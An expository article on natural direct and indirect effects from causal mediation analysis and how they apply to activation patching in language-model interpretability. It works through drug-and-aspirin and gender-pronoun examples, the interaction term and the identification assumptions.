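# Natural direct and indirect effects in neural network interpretability: definitions, assumptions and estimates

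## Mediation, language models and activation patching

A natural indirect effect is the part of a cause's effect on an outcome that passes through a chosen intermediate variable, and the natural direct effect is the part that does not. Both ideas developed in the study of medical treatments and exposures. Researchers now also use them in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's output by examining its internal parts. There, they ask how much of a cause's effect on the output passes through a particular part of the network.

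*Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) posed the problem of separating an exposure's direct effects from those that pass through an intermediate variable. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defined both effects for nonlinear systems, and *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied the definitions to language models. Researchers use the indirect effect to work out which parts of a model carry a behaviour. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses a user's request. The refusal might depend on an internal representation of toxicity, or on one that only registers the mention of a demographic group. Researchers cannot tell which from the reply alone, but a refusal that depends on toxicity is much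 more likely to generalise sensibly to new requests.

### The drug and the aspirin

The standard example of mediation comes from Pearl. A drug causes headaches as a side effect. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease or may strengthen or weaken the drug's effect. So the drug can affect recovery both directly and through the aspirin.

In mediation analysis, the drug is the treatment, aspirin is the mediator and recovery is the outcome. The total effect is the difference in recovery between taking the drug and not taking it, whether through aspirin or otherwise. A randomised trial estimates the average total effect directly by comparing a group that is given the drug with one that is not.

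A health service needs to know the total effect if patients will go on using aspirin as they do now. A manufacturer thinking of reformulating the drug to get rid of the headache needs to know the natural direct effect. Patients on the new version would take only as much aspirin as they take without the drug, and the manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work for them. For the natural indirect effect, we imagine withholding the drug but giving each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken on it. Any change in recovery must then come from the aspirin.

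The natural direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only when aspirin is present. If this patient gets the drug while aspirin is held at zero, nothing happens, so the natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone also does nothing for the disease, the natural indirect effect is zero too. Yet the patient recovers on the drug, because the drug and the aspirin work in combination. Neural networks contain combinations like this, and much of the difficulty in measuring effects inside them comes from deciding how to count these combinations.

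The only way to find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken on the drug is to treat that patient, who is then no longer untreated. Pearl credits Robins and Greenland with the point that measuring natural effects this way would mean testing the same people twice, with and without treatment. This is rarely feasible in medicine.

### How a transformer produces a score

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Most current language models are transformers.

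The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The split differs from model to model. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan et al., 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". Each token then gets a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and a head at a given position can draw only on that position and earlier ones. The MLP works on each position separately, passing its vector through a set of simple nonlinear units called neurons.

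GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that appears often in this literature, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 in total. A component here is any part of the network whose output a researcher can read and replace, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or a learned feature (a pattern across many neurons identified by a separate tool). A component's activation is the value it takes on a given input.

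Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vector they receive. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, but every component takes its input from it and adds its output back. For the attention part of one layer of GPT-2 small,

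stream after = stream before + head 1 + head 2 + … + head 12

and the MLP then adds its own output in the same way. Unrolling this through the layers, the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the earlier components.

After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model does this at every position in the prompt, although the prediction of interest is usually the one at the end.

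A vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens gives too many outputs to track, so researchers generally reduce them to one number. A common choice is the logit difference, the logit of one candidate next token minus the logit of another. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used it to study indirect object identification (IOI), a task that has since become a standard test case. The model is given an unfinished sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", and has to continue with "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. The outcome is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

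Because probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of logits, a logit difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as evidence that some name comes next, leaves the difference unchanged. The probability of the right name, which averaged 49%, lacks this property because it also falls when another continuation, such as "the", becomes more likely.

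### From patients to prompts

Vig and colleagues studied which parts of GPT-2 carry gender stereotypes. In one example, the model follows "The nurse said that" with "he" with a probability of 3.1% and "she" with a probability of 22.4%. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes these probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%. The word change is the treatment, and the outcome is the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she", which rises from about 0.14 to about 13.1. Vig and colleagues express the total effect as a proportional change, here an increase of nearly 93 times the starting value. The logarithm of the ratio is the logit difference between the two pronouns, which rises from about −2.0 to about 2.6, a total effect of 4.6 on this scale.

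The mediator is a model component between the changed word and the prediction. Vig and colleagues liken a neuron to the aspirin because both respond to the treatment and affect the outcome.

| Role | Drug study | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | taking the drug | reading "The man said that" |
| Baseline | not taking it | reading "The nurse said that" |
| Mediator | amount of aspirin | activation of one component |
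| Outcome | recovery | score for "he" against "she" |

If an attention head moves information from the second word to the last, the prompt's indirect effect through that head is the change in the pronoun score when the prompt still reads "nurse" but the head gives the output it would have given for "man". The prompt's direct effect, which bypasses the head, is the change when the prompt reads "man" but the head's output stays as it was for "nurse". The prompt that supplies the treatment is called the clean prompt, and the one that supplies the baseline is called the reference prompt. Many papers call the reference prompt the corrupted prompt, although "The nurse said that" contains no error, and the names only indicate the direction of the comparison.

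A researcher can easily run the same network on both prompts, as often as needed, and no run affects the next. Medical researchers can rarely do the equivalent with a patient. Vig and colleagues point out that they can produce the model's output under any intervention they can think of, whereas a patient in a trial gets one treatment and has one outcome.

The researcher has to choose the treatment, and the result depends on that choice. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The prompt is in English, concerns a particular landmark, and states a location. Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" picks out components that deal with the landmark, while comparing it with an Italian version of the same sentence picks out components that deal with language.

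In the IOI task, the indirect effect also depends on the reference prompt. One reference prompt swaps the roles, so that Mary gives the drink and "John" becomes the right answer. Another uses three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. A head whose output depends only on whether some name has occurred twice would produce the same output after the role swap, so its indirect effect would be zero, but it could have a large effect when the reference is the three-name prompt. An indirect effect is therefore a property of a component and a pair of prompts, and it makes little sense to report the effect without the prompts.

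### Activation patching in three runs

Activation patching is the experiment that puts one run's activation into another run. For the nurse example it goes as follows.

1. Run the model on "The man said that" and store the activation of the chosen component.
2. Run the model on "The nurse said that" and store the pronoun score.
3. Run the model on "The nurse said that" again. When the computation reaches the chosen component, replace its output with the one from the first run, then let the rest of the network carry on as usual and record the new score.

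The component's indirect effect for this pair of prompts is the score from the third run minus the score from the second. If the logit difference moved from −2.0 to −1.1, the indirect effect would be 0.9, compared with a total effect of 4.6. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the patched output is typically between the outputs for the two original prompts.

The third run is the same as the second up to the component and recomputes everything after it, so the measured effect includes how later heads and MLPs respond to the replacement. An effect "through" a head can therefore pass through several later components before reaching the output.

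One can also patch in the opposite direction, putting the "nurse" activation into the "man" run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising and the version in the list above denoising. The two results can differ a great deal, even after reversing the sign of one, because the rest of the network runs on a different prompt in each.

A network has a separate activation at each token position, so the two prompts should line up token by token. Vig and colleagues kept only professions that GPT-2 does not split into fragments, which helps keep the prompts aligned. To test every head in GPT-2 small, a researcher needs to do the first two runs once and the third run 144 times for each pair of prompts. This takes little compute for a small model but a lot for a large one with many thousands of components.

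Activation patching is also called interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal tracing. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the term "causal tracing" because some researchers use it for patching in general and others for the version that adds random noise to the prompt.

### Why there is always a way around

Suppose the component is head 7 in some layer. In the third run, the sum that leaves the attention part of that layer is

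stream before (nurse) + head 1 (nurse) + … + head 7 (man) + … + head 12 (nurse)

Only one term has changed. The stream that entered the layer still carries the original word vectors and everything the earlier layers computed from "nurse", and the other eleven heads still have their "nurse" outputs. Later components receive all of this along with the patched head's output. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the routes around a component its bypass, and observe that the residual stream guarantees one for every component. Patching a head can therefore never reroute the entire effect of the prompt through it.

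A researcher can close the bypass only by patching much more than a component. If they replace the full residual stream at one layer, at every position, the third run reproduces the first run's output, so the patch doesn't help locate the effect. Replacing the stream at a single position closes only part of the bypass. In a demonstration by Lincroft and colleagues, the model reads "The Colosseum is in the city of" and predicts "Rome". They take the stream at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and put it into the Colosseum run at the same layer, and the prediction becomes "Paris". The other positions are the bypass in this case, and they still carry what the model computed from the Colosseum prompt.

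The layers after the head are nonlinear, so the effect of the head's output on the score can depend on what else is in the stream. If those layers were linear, the bypass would be harmless, because its contribution would add to the head's without changing the head's effect. The same kind of interaction occurs in a patient for whom a drug works only with aspirin, but a language model can have hundreds of components that play the role of aspirin.

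Some recent designs do not use the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one that widens the residual stream into several parallel streams with learned mixing between them. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, point out that most interpretability techniques implicitly assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to several. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a design in which each component's input is a learned, weighted mixture of earlier outputs. In both designs, earlier outputs can still bypass any one component to reach later layers. This bypass may be harder to reason about, because where the mixing weights depend on the outputs themselves, patching one component can also change how much the other components contribute to later layers. Much of the published patching work uses GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3.1, which all keep the plain sum.

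## Theory: defining the direct and indirect effects of a component

In a patched run, the component takes its value from one prompt, while the paths that bypass it carry information from the other. To separate the contributions of the component and these paths, a researcher needs the output for each of the four possible combinations of prompts. Nearly every effect in this literature is a difference between two of these outputs.

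Let a be the clean prompt and a' the reference prompt. In the nurse example, a is "The man said that" and a' is "The nurse said that". M(a) is the component's value when the network runs on a, and Y is the outcome, such as the logit difference between "he" and "she". Y(a, M(a')) is the outcome when the network runs on a but the component is set to its value from a'. The scores below for the two ordinary runs are calculated from probabilities that Vig and colleagues reported, and the scores for the two patched runs are made up.

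| Outcome | Prompt the network reads | Source of the component's value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a') | nurse | nurse | −2.0 |
| Y(a) | man | man | 2.6 |
| Y(a', M(a)) | nurse | man | −1.1 |
| Y(a, M(a')) | man | nurse | 1.2 |

Y(a) equals Y(a, M(a)), because replacing an activation with itself changes nothing. This is true by construction in a network, but for patients it is an assumption, which *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart, 2020) lists as "composition".

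### The effects as differences

| Effect | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(a) − Y(a') | 4.6 |
| Natural direct effect | Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a') | 3.2 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') | 0.9 |
| Total indirect effect | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) | 1.4 |
| Total direct effect | Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) | 3.7 |

Both indirect effects measure how the output changes when the component switches from its "nurse" value to its "man" value and the prompt stays fixed. They differ only in which prompt the rest of the network receives. The two direct effects differ only in which value the component keeps when the prompt changes.

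The controlled direct effect also requires a value m, which the researcher picks. The component is held at m in both runs, and the effect is Y(a, m) − Y(a', m). For a single pair of prompts, the natural direct effect equals the controlled direct effect at m = M(a'). The two differ over a set of prompts because a controlled effect uses the same m for all of them, while a natural effect uses the value the component takes on each reference prompt. In Pearl's hiring example, the natural direct effect of an applicant's sex is the change in men's hiring rate if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women, with each man keeping his own qualifications. A controlled effect would compare hiring rates after giving every applicant the same qualifications.

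Whether the controlled direct effect is zero can depend on the choice of m. For Pearl's patient who needs both the drug and the aspirin, it is zero when aspirin is fixed at none and positive when aspirin is fixed at an effective dose. The natural direct effect for this patient is also zero.

The controlled direct effect has no indirect counterpart. Fixing the mediator blocks the indirect route and leaves the direct one open. Isolating the indirect route would require blocking the direct one, but Pearl points out that a direct link contains no variable for the researcher to fix. Holding the prompt at a' and setting the component to two chosen values, m and m', gives the difference Y(a', m) − Y(a', m'), which measures how strongly the component can affect the output. This difference could be large even for a head that gives the same output on both prompts and so transmits none of the effect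 of changing the prompt. An indirect effect therefore has to use the values that the component takes on the two prompts.

Pearl solved this by switching off routes instead of fixing variables. Given a chosen set of connections, each part of the network receives the new values along those connections and the values it would have received under a' along all others. The resulting change in output is the path-specific effect of the chosen set. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the pure indirect effect is the path-specific effect that remains after switching off a component's bypass, and that the natural direct effect is the one that remains after switching off the component's own connection to the residual stream. In both cases every later connection stays on, so later heads and MLPs recompute their outputs.

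The same definition covers narrower questions, such as how head A affects the output when head B reads from A. A might act only through B, or it might act on the output directly while B adjusts the strength of the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching whole components gives the same result in both cases. Path patching can tell them apart because it lets a patch reach only one chosen later component.

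### The three-way decomposition

In the example, the pure indirect effect and the natural direct effect add up to 4.1, and the total effect is 4.6. The missing 0.5 is the interaction:

interaction = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a')

This is the total indirect effect minus the pure indirect effect (1.4 − 0.9), and also the total direct effect minus the natural direct effect (3.7 − 3.2). A positive value means that switching the component raises the score more when the bypass carries the clean prompt.

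The proof that the three parts make up the total effect takes one line of cancellation. Write them out in full:

[Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')] + [Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a')] + [Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a')]

The two patched outcomes cancel because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Y(a') appears twice with a minus and once with a plus, which leaves Y(a) − Y(a'). The proof needs no assumptions about the network, so the result holds for any component, any pair of prompts and any numerical outcome. It also holds for averages over many prompts, although the average interaction can be zero even when individual interactions are large, if they have opposite signs.

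A researcher who wants only two parts has to put the interaction somewhere. Nguyen and colleagues describe the choice as one of order. Changing the prompt first and the component second gives

total effect = natural direct effect + total indirect effect (3.2 + 1.4)

and changing the component first gives

total effect = pure indirect effect + total direct effect (0.9 + 3.7).

In each case, the effect of the second change includes the interaction. Nguyen and colleagues think the existence of two answers shows that the original question assumed the total effect consists of two separate parts that do not interact. They do not regard it as a defect of the definitions.

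They recommend the first order, which pairs the natural direct effect with the total indirect effect, for researchers who take a direct effect for granted and want to know whether there is also a mediated one. This seems to suit a transformer component, which always has a bypass. The recommendation works less well when the bypass can produce the same output change as the component, because the total indirect effect may then be zero even if the component could have produced the whole change by itself.

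### Two effects with one name

Robins and Greenland introduced the terms "pure" and "total" for the two versions of each effect. Pearl called the pure indirect effect "natural", and Vig and colleagues followed him. In much of the later statistical literature, "natural indirect effect" means the total version. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, define it as Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')), averaged over a population, though they describe their terminology as Pearl's.

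The second convention is also used in language model research. In *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested whether models distinguish "Mia and Lin laughed", which implies that Mia laughed, from "Mia and Lin pushed a rock", which can be true if they only pushed it together. They state that their natural indirect effect is the total version and that Vig and colleagues use the pure version.

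| Work | Name for Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') | Name for Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) |
|---|---|---|
| Robins and Greenland | pure indirect effect | total indirect effect |
| Pearl | natural indirect effect | no separate name |
| Vig and colleagues | natural indirect effect | no separate name |
| Steen and Vansteelandt | pure indirect effect | natural indirect effect |
| Ban and colleagues | pure indirect effect | natural indirect effect |
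| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | pure indirect effect | natural indirect effect |

The natural direct effect is the same quantity in all of these works, although some also call it the pure direct effect.

Some apparent disagreements arise because "natural indirect effect" is used for two different quantities. Pearl shows that the total effect equals the natural direct effect plus the natural indirect effect in linear models, and Vig and colleagues add that a nonlinear model needs a no-interaction condition. Ban and colleagues say that the equation holds even with interactions and nonlinearities. Both statements are correct, because Ban and colleagues use the total version of the indirect effect, which already includes the interaction. They attribute the property to their use of log odds ratios, but using the total version is enough to produce it, and it would also hold for differences in probability.

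Activation patching gives the pure indirect effect when it patches the run on a' (denoising). When it patches the run on a (noising), the drop in the score is the total indirect effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' proof shows that the interaction is included only in noising estimates, although they warn that it has been present in every activation patching study. Because denoising leaves the interaction out, it can miss a component that matters only in combination with others.

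### Exchanging the two prompts

The labels also depend on which prompt the researcher calls clean. Vig and colleagues treat "nurse" as the baseline, but someone studying how the model produces the stereotype might reasonably call "The nurse said that" the clean prompt and "The man said that" the reference. The four runs would be exactly the same. What was Y(a, M(a')) would become Y(a', M(a)), and the new pure indirect effect would be

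Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a) = 1.2 − 2.6 = −1.4

which is the old total indirect effect with its sign reversed. The new total indirect effect would be −0.9, the old pure effect reversed. The direct effects trade places in the same way, and Pearl proves a version of this result for averages over a population. The interaction stays at 0.5, sign included, because its formula treats the two prompts alike.

The term "pure" is slightly misleading. Both indirect effects measure what happens when the component switches values against some background, and the pure effect depends on the reference background just as much as the total effect depends on the clean one. Some tasks have a natural baseline, such as a prompt that lacks the pattern under study. In others, such as the version of the IOI task that swaps the roles of Mary and John, either prompt could serve as the baseline. A report of a patching experiment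 therefore has to give the direction of the patch as well as the two prompts.

### Components that substitute for or depend on each other

Two toy networks show how far apart the two indirect effects can be. Let h be the output of the component and r the content of its bypass. Both equal 1 under a and 0 under a'. In the first network, either input is enough to produce the output:

Y = h + r − hr

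In the second, the output needs both:

Y = hr

A third network that simply adds its inputs, Y = h + r, is useful for comparison.

| | Either suffices | Both needed | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Y(a') | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y(a', M(a)) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y(a, M(a')) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pure indirect effect | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total indirect effect | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Natural direct effect | 1 | 0 | 1 |
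| Interaction | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first network, denoising the component restores the whole output, while noising it has no effect because the bypass still delivers a 1. Researchers who used only noising would conclude that the component is irrelevant. In the second network, denoising has no effect and noising destroys the output. This corresponds to Pearl's example of the patient.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same two cases as OR and AND gates. They interpret denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether the activation is necessary to maintain that behaviour. They suggest that OR structures correspond to parallel components, such as backup heads, which take over when another head fails, and that AND structures correspond to components that depend on one another in series.

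They also describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score for "Prize". The reference prompts consist of random words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the vectors of both words, since the output fails without any one of them. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already reflects all its inputs, while restoring the head's output does not help if "Peace" is still missing. A large pure effect can therefore belong to a component that only passes on what earlier components computed.

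Whether a network counts as AND or OR also depends on which prompt is the reference. If we exchange the two prompts in the network Y = hr, the treatment moves both inputs from 1 to 0. Switching either input alone now lowers the output to 0, so the pure indirect effect is −1 and the total indirect effect is 0. This is the OR pattern with the sign reversed. The interaction is still +1, so its sign has to be interpreted relative to the sign of the total effect. The two signs are opposite here, as they are in the original OR network.

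The gates are also a simplification. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that heads whose interactions have the same sign can relate quite differently to the other heads in a circuit, and we cannot detect these differences from single-component effects.

To study such relationships they define a second kind of interaction, between components that the researcher patches together. For two components A and B,

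effect of noising both = effect of noising A + effect of noising B + cross-interaction

Suppose h and r in the OR network are two heads. Noising either one alone has no effect, but noising both lowers the output by 1, so the cross-interaction is 1. A positive value means that each head matters more once the other is noised. The interaction of either head with its bypass is −1 in the same network. The signs differ because the cross-interaction starts from the clean run and measures the loss in output. A larger set has a term for every subset of two or more components, so a set of 26 heads has over 67 million terms. Inferring the effect of patching a whole set from the effects of its members requires knowing these terms or showing that they are small.

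### Interaction as curvature

The size of the interaction depends on how far the two prompts move the component and its bypass, and on how curved the rest of the network is. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive an exact formula. Let z be the residual stream just after the component has added its output, and let Ψ(z) be the outcome that the later layers compute from it. Write z' for the stream under a'. Changing the prompt to a moves the component's output by δ_M and the bypass by δ_B. Because the stream is a sum, the four outcomes are

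Y(a') = Ψ(z')

Y(a', M(a)) = Ψ(z' + δ_M)

Y(a, M(a')) = Ψ(z' + δ_B)

Y(a) = Ψ(z' + δ_M + δ_B)

The four points are the corners of a parallelogram. The value of Ψ at any point in the parallelogram is g(s, t) = Ψ(z' + s δ_M + t δ_B), with s and t between 0 and 1. Raising s from 0 to 1 switches the component, and raising t from 0 to 1 switches the bypass. The pure indirect effect is g(1, 0) − g(0, 0), the total indirect effect is g(1, 1) − g(0, 1), and the interaction is the total indirect effect minus the pure indirect effect.

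Each indirect effect is the integral over s of the slope ∂g/∂s, taken at t = 0 for the pure effect and at t = 1 for the total effect. The interaction is therefore the integral of the difference between the two slopes. That difference is itself an integral over t, of the rate at which the slope changes as the bypass switches. Putting the two integrals together gives

interaction = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∂²g/∂s∂t dt ds = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

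Here H̄ is the Hessian of Ψ, the matrix of its second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram. In the toy networks, both changes equal 1, and the mixed second derivative is 1 for hr and −1 for h + r − hr, so the interactions are 1 and −1, as in the table.

The formula leads directly to a bound:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)

The curvature at a point is the spectral norm of the Hessian, which is the largest absolute second derivative in any direction. Both results require Ψ to have continuous second derivatives. The smooth activation functions in GPT-2 and Llama meet this requirement, as do softmax and the usual normalisation layers. A network with ReLU units does not, because ReLU has a kink at zero, but the definition of the interaction from four runs still applies.

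The interaction is zero if changing the prompt leaves either the component or the bypass unchanged. It is also zero if the effects of changing the two are additive everywhere on the parallelogram. Nonlinearity causes interaction only where it combines the component with its bypass. The effects are therefore additive for a linear Ψ, but also for Y = h² + r², in which each input has a nonlinear effect that does not depend on the other.

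Similar prompts tend to produce small interactions. If both changes shrink by half and the largest curvature stays the same, the bound falls to a quarter, while the component's own effect falls by only about half. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use this to explain why Vig and colleagues found almost no interaction for attention heads on sentences that differed only in "she" and "he". The explanation is plausible, but the bound depends on the distance between activations, and changing one word can change some activations a lot. Large changes may also still produce a small interaction, because the bound is only an upper limit.

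Choosing similar prompts to avoid interaction can also eliminate the indirect effect, because a component that takes the same value on both prompts has none. This happens to the repeated-name head in the IOI task after the role swap.

### The choice of outcome scale

Ψ includes the last step, turning the model's scores into one number, so how the researcher calculates that number can create or remove an interaction. Suppose the noised run in the nurse example had scored 1.7 instead of 1.2. Switching the component would then add 0.9 to the logit difference on either prompt, and the interaction would be zero. The table applies four scales to these four runs. The second is Vig and colleagues' proportional change in the ratio of "he" to "she". The third is the probability of "he" when "he" and "she" are the only options, in percentage points. The fourth is 1 if the model prefers "he" and 0 if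 it prefers "she".

| Scale | Total effect | Natural direct | Pure indirect | Total indirect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4.6 | 3.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Proportional change in ratio | 98.5 | 39.4 | 1.5 | 59.0 | 57.6 |
| Probability of "he" | 81.2 | 72.6 | 13.1 | 8.5 | −4.5 |
| Preferred pronoun | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the ratio scale, more than half of the total effect is interaction. Equal steps in the logit difference multiply the ratio by equal factors, so the component's step adds more when the ratio is already high. On the probability scale, the interaction has the opposite sign, because the clean prompt brings the probability close to its maximum and the component can raise it less. On the last scale, the component has no effect, because it never changes which pronoun scores higher.

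Using a ratio doesn't have to produce an interaction. Steen and Vansteelandt show that the total effect, as a ratio, is the product of a direct ratio and an indirect one. In this example, the ratio rises about 99-fold, with the bypass multiplying it by about 40 and the component by about 2.5. Taking logarithms turns the product into the sum in the first row. The large interaction in the second row comes from subtracting 1 from each ratio and adding the results.

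Some interactions remain on a different outcome scale. In the network Y = hr, switching the component changes Y under the clean prompt but not under the reference prompt, and the same is true of any strictly increasing function of Y. A threshold, however, can make a sum look like a gate. When measured by accuracy, h + r looks like an OR gate if the model answers correctly whenever the sum is at least 1, and like an AND gate if the sum must be at least 2.

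Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because components add to the residual stream, and the logit difference is nearly a linear function of the final stream. A component can easily add 1 to the logit difference, but it has no simple way to add 20 percentage points to a probability, because adding 2 to a logit might raise the probability by 1 point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The argument is strongest for components near the end of the network, whose output goes through little besides the final normalisation before it affects the logit difference. An earlier component's output passes through many nonlinear layers, so its effect on the logit difference can include a large interaction.

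The logit difference can also overstate recovery, because the reference run usually favours the wrong answer. A patch that merely damages the model and flattens its predictions will lower the wrong answer's logit, which looks like a partial recovery of the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

Vig and colleagues repeated their analyses with three other measures and found broadly the same patterns across heads and layers, although the effects were less concentrated in a few components. Such agreement supports conclusions about where the effects are largest, but it does not establish how a component's effect divides into pure effect and interaction. Two of the three measures are also distances, which cannot be negative, so they do not distinguish a component that works against the total effect from one that contributes to it.

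## Theory: the assumptions needed to identify the effects

A researcher can compute all four outcomes in the nurse example by running one model on one pair of prompts. In a study of patients, the two mixed outcomes cannot be observed. One of them, Y(a, M(a')), is how a patient would do on the drug if they took the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug. Observing it would require the same patient under both treatments.

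Medical researchers therefore have to work out the average of Y(a, M(a')) from data on different patients, which requires assumptions. The data and assumptions identify a causal quantity if together they allow only one value for it. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) classes natural effects among the quantities that randomisation alone cannot identify. A randomised trial shows how some patients do with the drug and how others do without it, but not how any one patient would do in both cases.

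### Assumptions for studies of patients

Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, list four assumptions that are jointly sufficient. Applied to the drug and the aspirin, they are:

- Consistency: a patient on the drug takes the amount of aspirin M(a), and if that amount is m, the patient's outcome is Y(a, m). Aspirin therefore has to work the same way whether the patient chose it or a researcher assigned it.
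- Positivity: among patients with the same background characteristics, some take the drug and some do not, and every amount of aspirin occurs in both groups.
- No confounding: among patients with the same background characteristics, those who get the drug would not have responded differently from those who do not. Among patients on the same treatment, those who take more aspirin would not have responded differently to a given amount from those who take less.
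- Cross-world independence: among patients with the same background characteristics, the amount of aspirin a patient would take without the drug is unrelated to how that patient would do on the drug with any given amount. In symbols, Y(a, m) is independent of M(a').

Researchers can test the no-confounding assumption. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2021) describes a four-group trial in which both the treatment and the mediator, aspirin use, are assigned at random. If patients who were told to take aspirin do better or worse than patients on the same treatment who chose to take it, some hidden factor affects both aspirin use and recovery.

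No trial of the drug and the aspirin can test cross-world independence, because it connects what a patient would do in one situation with what would happen to that patient in another. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (Shpitser, 2012) describes it as ruling out hidden confounding between different counterfactual situations, and adds that researchers need it even if they randomise the treatment in one experiment and the mediator in another.

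### The mediation formula

Under the four assumptions, a researcher can calculate the average of Y(a, M(a')) from ordinary data. Write E for an average over patients and P for a proportion of them, and leave out the background characteristics. Then

E[Y(a, M(a'))] = Σₘ E[Y(a, m) | M(a') = m] · P(M(a') = m)

= Σₘ E[Y(a, m)] · P(M(a') = m)

= Σₘ E[Y | A = a, M = m] · P(M = m | A = a')

The first line groups patients by how much aspirin they would take without the drug, and needs no assumption. The second line assumes these groups would all respond alike on the drug, which is cross-world independence. The third line uses the other three assumptions to replace hypothetical quantities with averages from the data. Pearl derived this result, now called the mediation formula.

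Suppose that patients either take aspirin or do not, and that the proportion who take it is 0.2 without the drug and 0.7 with it. Among patients on the drug, 0.4 of those without aspirin recover and 0.6 of those with aspirin recover. The two averages are

E[Y(a)] = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54

E[Y(a, M(a'))] = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44

The total indirect effect is the difference, 0.10. Ten more patients in every hundred recover because the drug leads people to take aspirin. Multiplying the rise in aspirin use (0.5) by aspirin's effect on the recovery rate among patients taking the drug (0.2) gives the same answer more quickly.

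To calculate the pure indirect effect, the researcher needs to know how much aspirin changes the recovery rate when patients don't take the drug. If that rate is 0.3 without aspirin and 0.4 with it, the pure indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the remaining 0.05 is interaction.

These results depend heavily on cross-world independence. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) gives bounds on natural effects that hold without it when the treatment, mediator and outcome are binary. For example, if 0.8 of patients would take no aspirin without the drug, and 0.4 of patients would recover on the drug without aspirin, the proportion for whom both are true is between 0.2 and 0.4. The corresponding proportion for patients who would take aspirin is between 0 and 0.2. The average of Y(a, M(a')) is therefore between 0.2 and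 0.6, and the total indirect effect is between −0.06 and 0.34, so without cross-world independence the researcher can't tell whether the aspirin route helps patients or harms them.

### How cross-world independence can fail

In an example from Andrews and Didelez, the treatment is knee replacement surgery, the mediator is walking speed and the outcome is quality of life. They imagine a genetic marker that damages natural knees and makes surgical scars heal badly. Without surgery, people with the marker walk more slowly. With surgery, they walk as well as anyone else, because the marker cannot affect an artificial joint, but their scars lower their quality of life.

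Among people who had surgery, the marker affects quality of life but not walking speed. Among people who did not, it affects quality of life only by slowing their walking. Neither group shows confounding, yet the people who would walk slowly without surgery are the ones who would have a worse quality of life after it. Robins and colleagues construct a similar case with a drug for river blindness and show that even the trial with four groups would not reveal the problem.

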